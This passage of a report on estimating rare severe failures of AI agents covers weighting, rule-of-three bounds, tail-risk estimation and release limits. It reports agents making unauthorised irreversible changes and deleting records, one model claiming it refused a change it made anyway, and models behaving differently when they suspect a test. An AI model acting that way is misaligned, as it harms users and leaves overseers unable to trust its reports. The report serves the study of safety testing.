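| Blood clot in a lung or deep vein | 0.156 | 20.8% | 16.1% |
| Accidental cut or puncture | 0.147 | 3.6% | 2.6% |

Kidney injury that requires dialysis is the most harmful of the ten complications but makes up only 5% of the score, a third as much as blood clots. Frequency times harm is the right measure of how much damage each complication does across the country, but it is less helpful for spotting one hospital with a dangerous problem. If a hospital's dialysis cases doubled from the expected number, its PSI 90 would rise by only about 0.05, on a scale where 1 is as expected. In practice it would rise even less, because AHRQ smooths the ratios to reduce the effect of chance.

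A severe event can dominate a score if the harm weights differ enough. AHRQ's largest weight is about six times its smallest. That range may be reasonable for ten serious complications, but the costs in the running example differ far more.

Changing the weights can also change which hospitals are penalised, even if their care stays the same. Medicare cut payments by 1% for the quarter of hospitals with the worst scores on a measure that included PSI 90. Vsevolozhskaya and colleagues applied the scoring rules of four different years to the same performance data for 1,704 hospitals. Each year's rules penalised 426 of them, but only 15% of penalised hospitals were on all four lists. The 2016 and 2017 lists had just 40% of their hospitals in common, a drop they attribute entirely to new PSI 90 weights. Other parts of the scoring also changed in some years, so harm weighting doesn't explain all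 of the differences between the lists.

### The injury rate at Texas City

Better weights don't help if the average leaves out the events that lead to disaster. Before the Texas City refinery explosion, BP's executives relied too heavily on injury statistics, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007). The main statistic was the annual number of recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers. BP counted each death in this rate the same as an injury.

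In July 2004, the refinery's managers told a visiting senior executive that the rate was the "best ever". But according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's full report, the number of incidents in which equipment failed to contain its contents rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Three people died in accidents at the refinery in 2004, and BP raised the site's bonuses anyway. A senior safety executive later said that the company's leaders had considered stepping in but did not, because injury rates had improved.

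Insurance Journal (2012) reports that on the day of the explosion, contractors had just come back from a lunch celebrating their injury record. Five years later, on the day the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded, company officials were visiting it, partly to praise its crew for having no injuries that caused missed work.

If BP had given deaths more weight than injuries, the rate would have looked worse in 2004. But it still would have missed most of the leaks, because a leak that doesn't catch fire may injure nobody. Similarly, a tester who weights only actual harm would miss deletions that an agent attempted but that were blocked. The Safety Board found that BP tracked the number of leaks but didn't manage it. In 2003, the refinery also stopped using the completion of process-safety repairs and other follow-up work to calculate bonuses. The share of this work completed on time fell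 from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004.

Texas City is strong evidence that a refinery can have a good injury rate and still be at serious risk of an explosion, but it doesn't show that a better metric would have prevented this one. Managers already knew about the danger. The refinery's own safety plan, written the same month as the explosion, warned that the site would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months. BP had also been cutting budgets while equipment fell into disrepair.

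### The case for expected loss

A defender of averages could accept all of these examples and say the weights are wrong. The safety score gives destroyed accounts too little weight, and the old PSI 90 gave punctures too much. The remedy would be cardinal weights, where an outcome with twice the weight is twice as bad. Expected loss, the sum of each outcome's probability times its weight, then correctly ranks A ahead of B.

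For a company that runs millions of similar tasks, expected loss is also close to actual loss, because good and bad luck mostly cancel out. A more general argument for using averages doesn't depend on repetition. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions is, in effect, maximising the average of *some* numerical value. A cautious company can therefore use an average too, as long as it weights the worst outcomes heavily enough to reflect its caution.

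Many small harms can also add up to more than a large one. If 20,000 customers each lose five minutes to a misspelt name, together they lose nearly 1,700 hours, which is most of a working year for one person. An evaluator who looks only at the worst failures would miss this loss.

Suppose agent C never destroys an account but sends 3,000 refunds to the wrong customers in 10,000 tasks. At $200 each, its failures cost $600,000, compared with $408,000 for B's. A company that always chose the agent with the fewest severe failures would choose C, and 30% of its tasks would go wrong.

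Any method of comparing agents by their failures implies weights, even if nobody chooses them deliberately. The failure rate weights all failures equally, and a rule that always puts severe failures first counts one severe failure as worse than any number of minor ones. Expected loss at least makes the weights explicit, so other people can object to them.

This is a good argument for calculating expected loss and against banning averages, but a weaker one for relying on expected loss alone.

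### Uncertain weights

The argument holds only if the weights are sound, which testers rarely know. B is cheaper than C if a destroyed account costs $100,000, but C becomes cheaper above $148,000. Few companies could estimate the cost of a destroyed account that closely, once they include lawsuits and customers who leave. But A beats B over such a wide range of costs that the exact figure hardly matters. Testers should therefore publish the cost at which the ranking changes, so that readers can judge whether the real cost might reverse it.

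Equal weights need justification, just as any other weights do. *The problem with composite indicators* describes how NHS England weighted every question in its patient experience scores equally because it had no robust evidence for any other weights. It had no robust evidence for equal weights either. The same paper warns that a different choice of weights might give a hospital almost any rank.

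One agent is at least as good as another under any weights that increase with severity if it has no more failures in total, no more that are moderate or worse, and no more that are severe. Neither A nor B meets this condition, because A has more failures in total and B has more severe ones, so choosing between them requires a judgment about what an account is worth.

### Losses without a limit

Expected loss is a poor guide to losses that a company can't survive, because a destroyed company can't make up the loss on later tasks. Suppose an agent saves $10 per task but has a one-in-a-million chance on each task of destroying a company worth $5 million. The expected loss is only $5 per task, so the agent appears to be worth using. At 10,000 tasks a day, however, the company has a 63% chance of being destroyed within 100 days.

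The defender can reply that the company should weight its own destruction at more than $5 million. That is fair in principle, but the whole decision then depends on a number the company can't get from invoices or past repair bills.

Some losses may not have a usable average. If losses ten times as large are only ten times as rare, then losses of around $1,000, $10,000, $100,000 and so on each add the same amount to the expected loss. The total keeps growing as long as larger losses are possible. Real losses have a maximum, but that maximum may affect the average more than anything a tester observed. Tail measures, which look only at the worst outcomes, make this dependence easier to see.

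### Who bears the loss

An average also leaves out who is harmed. A company that switched from A to B would spare its customers 290 minor failures and 14 moderate ones, but four customers would permanently lose their records. Expected loss can add up these gains and losses, but they fall on different people. A $100,000 loss could close a small firm, but spread over 20,000 customers it would cost each of them $5.

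The company may also count only its own costs. If it pays nothing to the four customers, B's failures cost it $8,000 and A's cost it $12,250, so B becomes the cheaper choice. The owners of the company worth $5 million have a similar incentive, because they can't lose more than the company is worth, however much damage its agent does to other people. In the PocketOS case, the people waiting at the rental counters had no say in whether the software company used an agent or what the agent could access.

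Full compensation would remove much of this objection, since the company would bear the losses its agent causes. But compensation works only where money can make up for the loss. A customer whose only copy of a legal record is gone may accept a payment and still be unable to prove their case.

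## Estimating how often rare severe failures happen

Agent B's higher cost depends on four severe failures in 10,000 runs, against none for agent A. With counts this small, luck could explain much of the difference.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent has the same probability p of a severe failure on every run, and the runs are independent. The probability of n runs without a severe failure is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that brings this probability down to 5%:

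(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

upper bound ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were higher than the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* derives the exact bound in the same way for small medical trials. Doctors call the approximation the rule of three. It has been in the medical literature since 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, and drug companies use it when a trial finds no cases of a suspected side effect.

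Agent A's 10,000 clean runs therefore rule out only severe failure rates above about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, failures costing $100,000 each would raise A's cost per task from $1.23 to about $31. The lower bound on the failure rate after a clean record is zero, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, so the runs can't show whether severe failures are rare or impossible.

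Agent B's four severe failures are consistent with a true rate between 1.1 and 10.2 per 10,000 (an exact two-sided 95% interval). Its cost per task could be from about $12 to $103, which overlaps A's range.

If both agents had the same severe failure rate, each of the four severe failures would be equally likely to come from either agent. All four would come from B one time in 16, and all four from A just as often, so a split this uneven would happen by chance one time in eight (p = 0.125). This result therefore doesn't show that A's severe failure rate is lower. Six severe failures from B and none from A would have met the usual 5% standard. If the true rates were four in 10,000 for B and zero for A, testing each agent on 20,000 tasks would produce at least six severe failures about 81% of the time.

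Even so, a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely gives a 97% probability that A's rate is lower. A company that has to choose today should still choose A, but it shouldn't tell its customers that A is proven safer.

### How many runs are enough

A small test would probably miss the problem. In 200 tasks, B would have only about an 8% chance of even one severe failure. The table shows how the one-sided upper bound grows with the number of severe failures and how many runs a tester needs to show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000.

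| Severe failures in the test | Upper bound after 10,000 runs | Runs needed to show a rate below 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 per 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 per 10,000 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6.3 per 10,000 | 630,000 |
| 4 | 9.2 per 10,000 | 915,000 |

A good agent can easily fail such a test. An agent with a true severe failure rate of 1 in 300,000, a third of the target rate, would complete 300,000 runs without a severe failure only 37% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 2.8 million.

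A bad agent can also pass if its developer keeps retesting it. An agent with a true severe failure rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 has a 5% chance of completing 300,000 runs without one. If the developer restarts the count after each severe failure without changing the agent, it will more likely than not pass within 14 attempts. Testers should therefore report every attempt.

The 95% standard is only a convention, and higher stakes require more evidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts with even odds that the model is safe. This regulator would need 915 clean tests if the harm rate were 1 in 100, but 92,097 if it were 1 in 10,000. The rule of three gives about 300 and 30,000. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), an agent reliability benchmark, uses the rule of three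 to plan a few hundred runs for each condition where the goal is to show a damage rate below 1%. That is practical for a 1% claim, but the approach quickly becomes less practical for rarer failures, which need many more runs.

The count of clean runs is also only as reliable as the grading. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that reports no serious side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If graders catch only 90% of severe failures, the bound rises from 3/n to 3.3/n. Only tasks where the failure was possible count toward n, so if agent A could delete an account in just 100 of its 10,000 tasks, n is 100 and the bound is about 3%.

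### Repeated runs and new tasks

Repeating the same task doesn't provide independent evidence about other tasks. Suppose a tester runs 100 tasks 100 times each, and all 10,000 runs are clean. But suppose one real task in 100, such as merging two customers who share a name, makes the agent destroy an account every time. There is a 37% chance that the tester's 100 tasks include none of this kind, in which case more repeats would not reveal the failure. The tester can rule out such tasks only if they make up more than about 3% of real work. Applying 3/n to all 10,000 runs would give 0.03%, which is a hundred times too low.

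Developers' published zeros are often hard to interpret for this reason. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) looked for a zero or near-zero result in documents from several AI developers. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of one task. Anthropic's was a count of tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and Google's was a count of challenges, with 5 to 30 attempts at each. None of these numbers can be used directly as n in the formula. The audit used only the earliest suitable document from each developer, so it doesn't show how common the practice is.

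Retries during real use raise the upper bound on the failure rate per task. If the bound is 3 in 10,000 per attempt and an agent makes ten attempts at each task, the bound per task is about 30 in 10,000. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) develops bounds for agents with a limited number of attempts at a multi-step task, but warns that these bounds depend on assumptions the tests don't check.

### Do dangerous tasks fail every time?

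A tester could identify the dangerous tasks by running each task once if those tasks caused damage on every run. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) tested whether they do by running nine models on 20 simulated customer-service and IT tasks, in 2,128 runs. Most tasks had 8 or 16 runs per model, and one had up to 32. Each run started with a fresh copy of the database. A program then compared the final database with the original to look for irreversible changes outside the task's scope, so the results didn't depend on a language model's judgement.

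The main task required an agent to get approval from a review board before making a change. All seven models in the table made unauthorised changes in at least one run, but none did so in every run.

| Model | Runs with damage | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12 of 16 | 75% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12 of 32 | 38% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 4 of 16 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 of 32 | 16% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4 of 32 | 13% |
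| Qwen3 32B | 1 of 16 | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 16 | 6% |

"Damage" here is a broader category than "severe failure" in the running example. Someone can reset the database field after an unapproved change, but Khurdi counts the change as irreversible because nobody can get approval after the fact. Some of the other damage was irreversible in the ordinary sense. In 9 of its 16 runs on another task, Mistral's model deleted records that the available tools could not restore.

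Claude Opus 4.6 did damage on only one of the 20 tasks, while the smallest model did damage on seven. But a tester who ran Opus on that task once would miss the problem 84% of the time, and would need about 18 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

Khurdi took every pair of model and task that caused damage at least once and calculated how often a single run would miss the damage. The average was 80% for the 13 pairs among the models used to develop the test. This is probably too low an estimate for all dangerous pairs, because a pair that causes damage in 1% of runs would usually cause none in eight runs and so wouldn't be counted.

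Khurdi held out three other models while developing the tasks, then used them as a test. Their miss rate was 57.5%, but this came from only five damaging pairs, and Khurdi had decided in advance that at least eight were necessary. Weighting the pairs by damage lowers the rate to 49.4%, just below the 50% that the plan required. Khurdi reports the result as underpowered and declined to add weaker models just to reach eight pairs. None of the five pairs failed every time, but this is weak evidence that tasks that always fail are rare, because it rules out only the possibility that they make up more than 45% of damaging pairs.

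Khurdi concludes that testing before release can't certify an agent, and that safeguards should check each run when the agent commits a change. The study shows that one clean run doesn't prove that a task is safe. But Khurdi designed the tasks to cause damage often, so the study can't show how common damage is in real work. To estimate how often an agent causes damage overall, running 10,000 different tasks once each is better than running 100 tasks 100 times each. Repeats are more useful for finding which tasks are dangerous.

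The study also helps to show how much repeats are worth. A common approximation is:

effective runs = total runs / (1 + (runs per task − 1) × correlation)

The correlation is 0 if the choice of task makes no difference to the risk, and 1 if all runs of a task end the same way. Khurdi measured 0.21 across the held-out models and the two Claude models. At that value, 100 tasks with 100 runs each give about as much information as 455 independent runs, and repeating a single task never gives more than about five independent runs would. The correlation might be quite different for much rarer failures, so these figures are only a rough guide.

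The database comparison revealed failures that a grader who read only the transcript would have recorded as safe runs. In 12 of its 16 runs on the approval task, Llama 3.3 70B wrote that it had refused to make the change but made it anyway.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Counting treats every clean run alike, but some clean runs come closer to failure than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this information to forecast failures that never occurred in a test. Their method has four steps:

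1. For each test query, estimate the probability p that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of how rare it is.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in real use, and convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The largest values from many distributions follow similar patterns, so a forecaster doesn't need to know the shape of the whole distribution.

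Suppose a tester tries 1,000 queries. The riskiest has a 1% chance of producing a harmful response, and the tenth riskiest has a 0.1% chance. If the other scores lie on the same line, the forecast is as follows.

| Riskiest query in | Chance of a harmful response | −ln p | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 6.9 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1% | 4.6 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 4.6% | 3.1 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 13% | 2.0 | Forecast |

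Each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p by two-thirds, which moves the score up by the same amount each time.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the probability of failure on the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude). The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

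Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating any responses. In a smaller test that sampled real responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was only a factor of about 1.5.

The first step is the main obstacle for agents, because a tester who wants to know how likely an agent is to delete an account has to run the whole task many times. Running 1,000 tasks 100 times each takes 100,000 runs, and 100 runs per task are still too few to measure a probability much below 1%. The method also assumes that real queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and Jones and colleagues checked it only for deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test.

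### Training a model to have predictable failures

The straight-line forecast can be badly wrong if the most dangerous kind of query is too rare to appear in the test. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used Jones and colleagues' method on real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried.

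They then changed the model instead of the forecasting method to make the forecasts more accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of tasks at random into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set. They forecast the deployment set's highest risks from the test set and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast error. The forecasts could also become accurate if the model became reliably dangerous, so their main version allowed only adjustments aimed at lowering a task's risk.

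In one experiment, a small language model had to keep a password secret. Only 0.32% of the prompts were of the most dangerous kind, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, equivalent to a factor of nearly eight in the ordinary error. Training the model only to lower its risk reduced the squared error by a factor of less than six.

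The results were less impressive elsewhere. In a simulated maze with traps, training for accurate forecasts cut the squared error by a factor of 14, but ordinary training for a better score cut it by a factor of 15. The forecast training did better only after the researchers corrected both forecasts for their usual bias. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the forecast training cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of prompts.

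A model might learn to score as safe without being safe. In the password game, for example, the risk score covers only the first word of the reply, so the model could reveal the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked this with 8,064 longer replies from a four-billion-parameter model. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained model in none. The method is promising for developers who must assess many small sets of tasks. However, it needs a large set of training tasks that already includes the dangerous kind, and Schwarzer and Niekum trained no model larger than eight billion parameters.

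### Sampling from an unsafe copy

A tester can also make failures more common on purpose and then correct for having done so. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make an unsafe copy of a model by adding a pattern to its internal activity that weakens its tendency to refuse. They sample responses from the copy, then weight each harmful one by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the copy:

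estimated risk = average of (probability under original / probability under copy), counting harmless responses as zero

For example, suppose 250 of 500 responses from the copy are harmful, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to produce each of them. The estimate is 250 × (1/5,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000. If the tester sampled 500 responses from the original model instead, they would have about a 5% chance of seeing at least one harmful response.

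Angell and colleagues tested five fairly small models on 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B's single most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of requests, but when the researchers sampled 10,000 responses to each request, they got at least one harmful response for 74% of them. Importance sampling gave similar results with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

They also found that rewording a request could greatly change the risk of a harmful answer. One model had an estimated chance of about one in a million of answering a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes harmfully, but the chance was 19% when the question was worded slightly differently. An accurate estimate for one prompt can therefore be a poor guide to how the model will respond to real users.

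The lowest of these estimates are hard to check, because 10,000 ordinary samples can't verify a probability of one in a million. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, avoided this problem by choosing events whose true probabilities they could establish separately. The events were simple properties of text from two small models, such as whether certain words appeared. Their method trains the weights of a copy of the model to produce the event, and doesn't need any examples of it first. For one type of event with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. For events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of estimates on the smaller model were typically within a factor of 16 of the truth. Because the tests used small models and simple events, it is unclear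 how well the method would work for an agent that takes dozens of actions.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) makes a comparison like the one between agents A and B. Two thousand runs of a model before and after extra training typically produced no failures, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the training had helped. Their method reverses the effect of the training to make failures more common, then uses the higher rates to estimate the original ones.

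These methods need access to the model's internal workings or its exact output probabilities, which companies that buy agents often lack. They can also miss one kind of failure entirely. If the original agent sometimes destroys accounts by merging them but the unsafe copy almost always uses the delete command, a small sample from the copy will probably contain no merges, and the estimate will be too low. Angell and colleagues studied only single replies from models that don't reason before answering, though they describe how to extend the method to longer interactions.

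### The average cost of the worst runs

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst runs, where the tester chooses what share of all runs to include. For the worst 1% of 10,000 runs, the tester adds up the 100 largest losses and divides by 100.

| Worst 100 runs | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Severe, at $100,000 | 0 | 4 |
| Moderate, at $200 | 50 | 36 |
| Minor, at $5 | 50 | 60 |
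| Total cost | $10,250 | $407,500 |
| CVaR | $102.50 | $4,075 |

B's worst runs cost about 40 times as much as A's. An older measure, value at risk, doesn't show this difference because it gives only the cost at the edge of the worst 1%. The hundredth most expensive run is a minor failure for both agents, so both have a value at risk of $5.

CVaR is still an average, so it can hide how losses are distributed. B's $4,075 averages 4 disasters and 96 cheap failures, and one $400,000 loss would give the same result as four $100,000 losses. CVaR also depends on the same few severe failures as the cost per task. If A's true rate were at its upper bound of 3 per 10,000, its CVaR would be about $3,100. B's could plausibly be anywhere from about $1,200 to $10,300.

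For rare failures, CVaR may add almost nothing to the ordinary average. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* that CVaR is proportional to the average when failures are rarer than the chosen share of worst runs. The worst 5% of each agent's runs includes all its failures, so its CVaR at that level is 20 times its cost per task. Even at 1%, B's CVaR is almost exactly 100 times its cost per task. A smaller share would separate the severe failures from the rest, but the worst 0.01% of this test is a single run.

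A comparison of real models shows a similar pattern. In *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026), AI judges scored eleven models' responses to 901 socially sensitive prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly lower average risk score than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.45 against 0.46), but a higher average over its worst 5% of prompts (3.78 against 3.50). Abhishek and colleagues argue that averages conceal such differences. But this is the only pair of models whose order changes between the two measures, and they acknowledge that models with similar scores often can't be reliably separated.

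### Testing the steps that matter most

Most complete runs never reach a point where the agent could do serious damage. If a tester can save the state of a run and restart from there, it makes sense to spend more of the budget on the dangerous steps.

Suppose agent B reaches a decision about merging accounts in 1% of tasks, and destroys an account in 4% of those cases. In 10,000 complete runs, the tester would expect four severe failures, and the standard error would be about 50% of the estimated rate. The tester could instead use 8,000 complete runs to measure how often B reaches the decision, save the roughly 80 cases where it does, and start another 2,000 runs from those saved points. The standard error would then be about 16%. The gain would be smaller if the danger depended mainly on which accounts were involved, because the 2,000 restarts would cover only those 80 or so cases.

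In this example the tester already knows which step is dangerous. Bourigault and colleagues developed a method for finding such steps:

1. Run a small pilot with the same number of trials at each step.
2. Use the results to estimate how much the outcome of one trial at each step could change the CVaR.
3. Spend most of the remaining budget on the steps with the largest effects, but keep some trials for every step.
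4. Calculate the final CVaR from the new trials only.

In a simulated walk beside a cliff, the method's estimate of the worst-10% CVaR had a mean squared error 76% lower than an estimate from complete runs using the same amount of simulation. Its error was also 41% lower than that of a method that tested each step in proportion to how often the walker reached it.

When every step mattered equally, the method's mean squared error was more than four times that of an equal split. The pilot is its weak point, because a dangerous step that happens to produce no disaster in the pilot looks safe and gets few further trials. Bourigault and colleagues therefore developed a safer version that also accounts for how often each step occurs. In six-step reviews of financial questions by one small language model, this version's mean squared error was between 29% and 64% of that from complete runs.

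The safer version did not always beat simpler alternatives. On three-step reviews of financial questions, a similar method that targeted the ordinary average did clearly better in 15 of 16 comparisons. In many of these reviews, failures were rare enough that CVaR moved in line with the average, so the extra complexity wasn't worthwhile. The language-model experiments also used recorded responses, so nobody has yet shown how much the method would save with a live agent.

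### Failures that no test contains

All of these methods can miss a kind of failure that never comes up in testing, because the extrapolated line, the unsafe copy and the pilot each start from a failure that somebody has already thought to define or measure. For example, if an agent never has the chance to send an email during testing, the results can't show whether it would leak data by email.

A tester can at least estimate how likely the next run is to show a new kind of failure. The Good-Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of runs. If five kinds of failure each appeared once in agent B's 10,000 runs, the next run has about a 5 in 10,000 chance of showing a new one. The idea is that if many kinds have appeared only once, there are probably more that haven't appeared yet.

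Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, turn this idea into an upper bound that stays valid however often the tester checks it. For each possible rate of new kinds of failure, they imagine a gambler who bets that the true rate is lower. The gambler wins a little on every run without a new kind of failure and loses when one appears. If the gambler becomes rich enough, the possible rate being tested is probably too high. On records of real coding sessions, their bound was tighter than one based on the Good–Turing method, even when the Good–Turing bound assumed that the tester would check only once.

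The bound covers how often new kinds of failure occur, not how bad they are. A company might accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of a new kind of spelling mistake, but not the same chance of a new kind of failure that destroys the whole customer database. The method also needs a rule for deciding whether a failure is new, and test tasks that either resemble real ones or differ from them in a known way.

In practice, use often changes in ways that nobody has measured. A company may give the agent a new tool, or customers may start making different requests. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two collections of tasks can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still have very different worst cases in a large enough deployment. If a test doesn't include a stray access token like the one in the PocketOS case, it can't show what an agent would do with one. Clean runs from an old version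 of the model also don't support the same bound for a new version.

The last problem is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. If an agent takes more care when it suspects an evaluation, 300,000 clean runs show only that it is safe under those conditions. The methods that use an unsafe copy don't solve this, because they estimate how the original model would respond to the same test prompts. An agent can also take less care when it believes it is in a test. In the security exercises that went wrong at Anthropic, the models discounted evidence that the systems they were attacking were real.

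A tester can look for such differences by comparing how often common failures occur in testing and in real use. Agent A had minor failures in 4.5% of its test runs, so 2,000 real tasks should produce about 90. If they produce 150, the test wasn't representative, and the tester shouldn't trust its bound on severe failures. A count near 90 is only mildly reassuring, because an agent could misspell names equally often in both settings but delete accounts only in real use.

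## Setting release limits and reporting results

Before a company releases an agent, it has to decide how many failures it will accept at each severity level. A simple and cautious rule is to set a limit for each level and require the upper confidence bound on the agent's failure rate at that level to fall within it. The agent must meet every limit, so a good result at one level can't make up for a bad one at another.

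Suppose the company in the running example sets the limits below, per 10,000 tasks. The bounds are one-sided and 95%, like those for rare failures above.

| Level | Limit | Agent A's upper bound | Agent B's upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 600 | 486 | 182 |
| Moderate | 75 | 63 | 48 |
| Severe | 0.1 | 3.0 | 9.2 |

Both agents pass the limits for minor and moderate failures, but neither passes the limit for severe ones. B's true rate of severe failures is probably at least 1.1 per 10,000, eleven times the limit, so B is too dangerous. A's true rate could be anywhere from zero to thirty times the limit, so the test is inconclusive. An agent passes if its upper bound is below the limit and fails if its lower bound is above it. If the limit falls between the two bounds, the company needs more evidence.

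The release limit should apply to the upper bound on the failure rate, which is higher when a developer tests less. If the limit applied to the observed rate, an agent with a single clean run would pass.

A limit is easier to judge as a yearly total. At a million tasks a year, a limit of 0.1 destroyed accounts per 10,000 tasks allows ten a year. A manager who would be unwilling to tell customers that number should choose a lower limit.

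*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends a similar rule, with hard caps on catastrophic events and on violations of fixed rules. Developers then make the agent as useful, fast and cheap as they can within those caps. For safety-critical work, it suggests a rule of thumb that catastrophic events occur in fewer than 0.1% of high-risk test scenarios. Such a cap means little until the tester says which runs count as high-risk. Agent B would pass if all 10,000 of its runs counted, since its upper bound is 0.092%, but it would clearly fail, at 4%, if only 100 tasks counted, as in the earlier example of task mix. Even a rate of 0.1% would cost $100 per task, at $100,000 per account.

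Good results at one severity level shouldn't offset bad results at another, as a test of voice agents shows. In *Inquesto Score*, Baali and Raj (2026) ran 13 versions of an agent that answers billing calls, with 306 simulated calls each. A call passed if the agent achieved the caller's goal without a functional failure or anything worse. The best version passed 45% of its calls but had 11 critical failures, which include serving an impostor and changing an account before verifying the caller. Two versions that passed only 26% and 19% had no critical failures. A company that chose by pass rate would therefore have picked an agent with a known security problem. For the other two versions, zero critical failures in 306 calls shows only that the rate is probably below about 1%.

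### Targets from aviation and industry

The American aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, as Rabanser and colleagues note. It applies separately to each way an aircraft's systems could cause a catastrophe, such as losing all flight controls. Less severe failures have looser targets of about one per 10 million flight hours for "hazardous" failures and one per 100,000 for "major" ones.

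The billion comes from a short calculation. Aircraft once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and their systems caused roughly a tenth of these. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic system failures and divided the total among them:

one in a million × 1/10 × 1/100 = one in a billion

Agent testers can likewise divide a total limit among the ways an agent can fail. If an agent could cause a severe loss in ten different ways, a combined limit of 1 in 100,000 leaves an average of 1 in a million for each.

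IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sets four safety integrity levels (SILs) for protective functions, such as shutting off gas when the pressure gets too high. If the function has to act no more than once a year, the standard limits the average probability that it fails when needed. If it acts more often or continuously, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour.

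| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

The columns differ by a factor of 10,000, mainly because a year has nearly 9,000 hours, so a figure without its unit is easy to misread. Rabanser and colleagues describe SIL 4 as a failure probability below 1 in 100,000 without giving a unit. The standard's upper limit for SIL 4 is 1 in 10,000 per demand or 1 in 100 million per hour.

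These numbers don't transfer directly to agents. An agent has no natural equivalent of a flight hour, since one task may take a single action and another several hundred. Faster hardware also raises an agent's failures per hour, even if its failure rate per task stays the same. At 100 tasks an hour, agent B would destroy 0.04 accounts per hour, 40 million times aviation's target. But losing an account is much less serious than crashing an airliner, so the comparison is little help in deciding whether to release B.

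Nobody could verify aviation's target by testing alone, either. By the rule of three, that would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the known failure rates of parts and from evidence that backups fail independently. They leave software errors out of this calculation and require stricter development and checking for software whose failure would be more dangerous. A language model has no parts with known failure rates, and a second copy of the same model is not an independent backup.

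Safety integrity levels (SILs) suit the safeguards around an agent better than they suit the agent itself, because they describe how reliably a protective function works. A check on deletions, for example, has one narrow job, and a tester can try it with hundreds of bad requests in a day.

### Success that damages something else

*ANI-Gamut*, the benchmark for agents that configure computer networks, sets a target closer to an agent's work. The target, based on network operators' "five nines" standard, is that agents damage existing services in no more than about 1 in 100,000 runs. A program outside the agent checks those services after each run, and the run gets one of four labels.

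| | No existing service damaged | An existing service damaged |
|---|---|---|
| New service works | Clean success | Dangerous success |
| New service doesn't work | Clean failure | Destructive failure |

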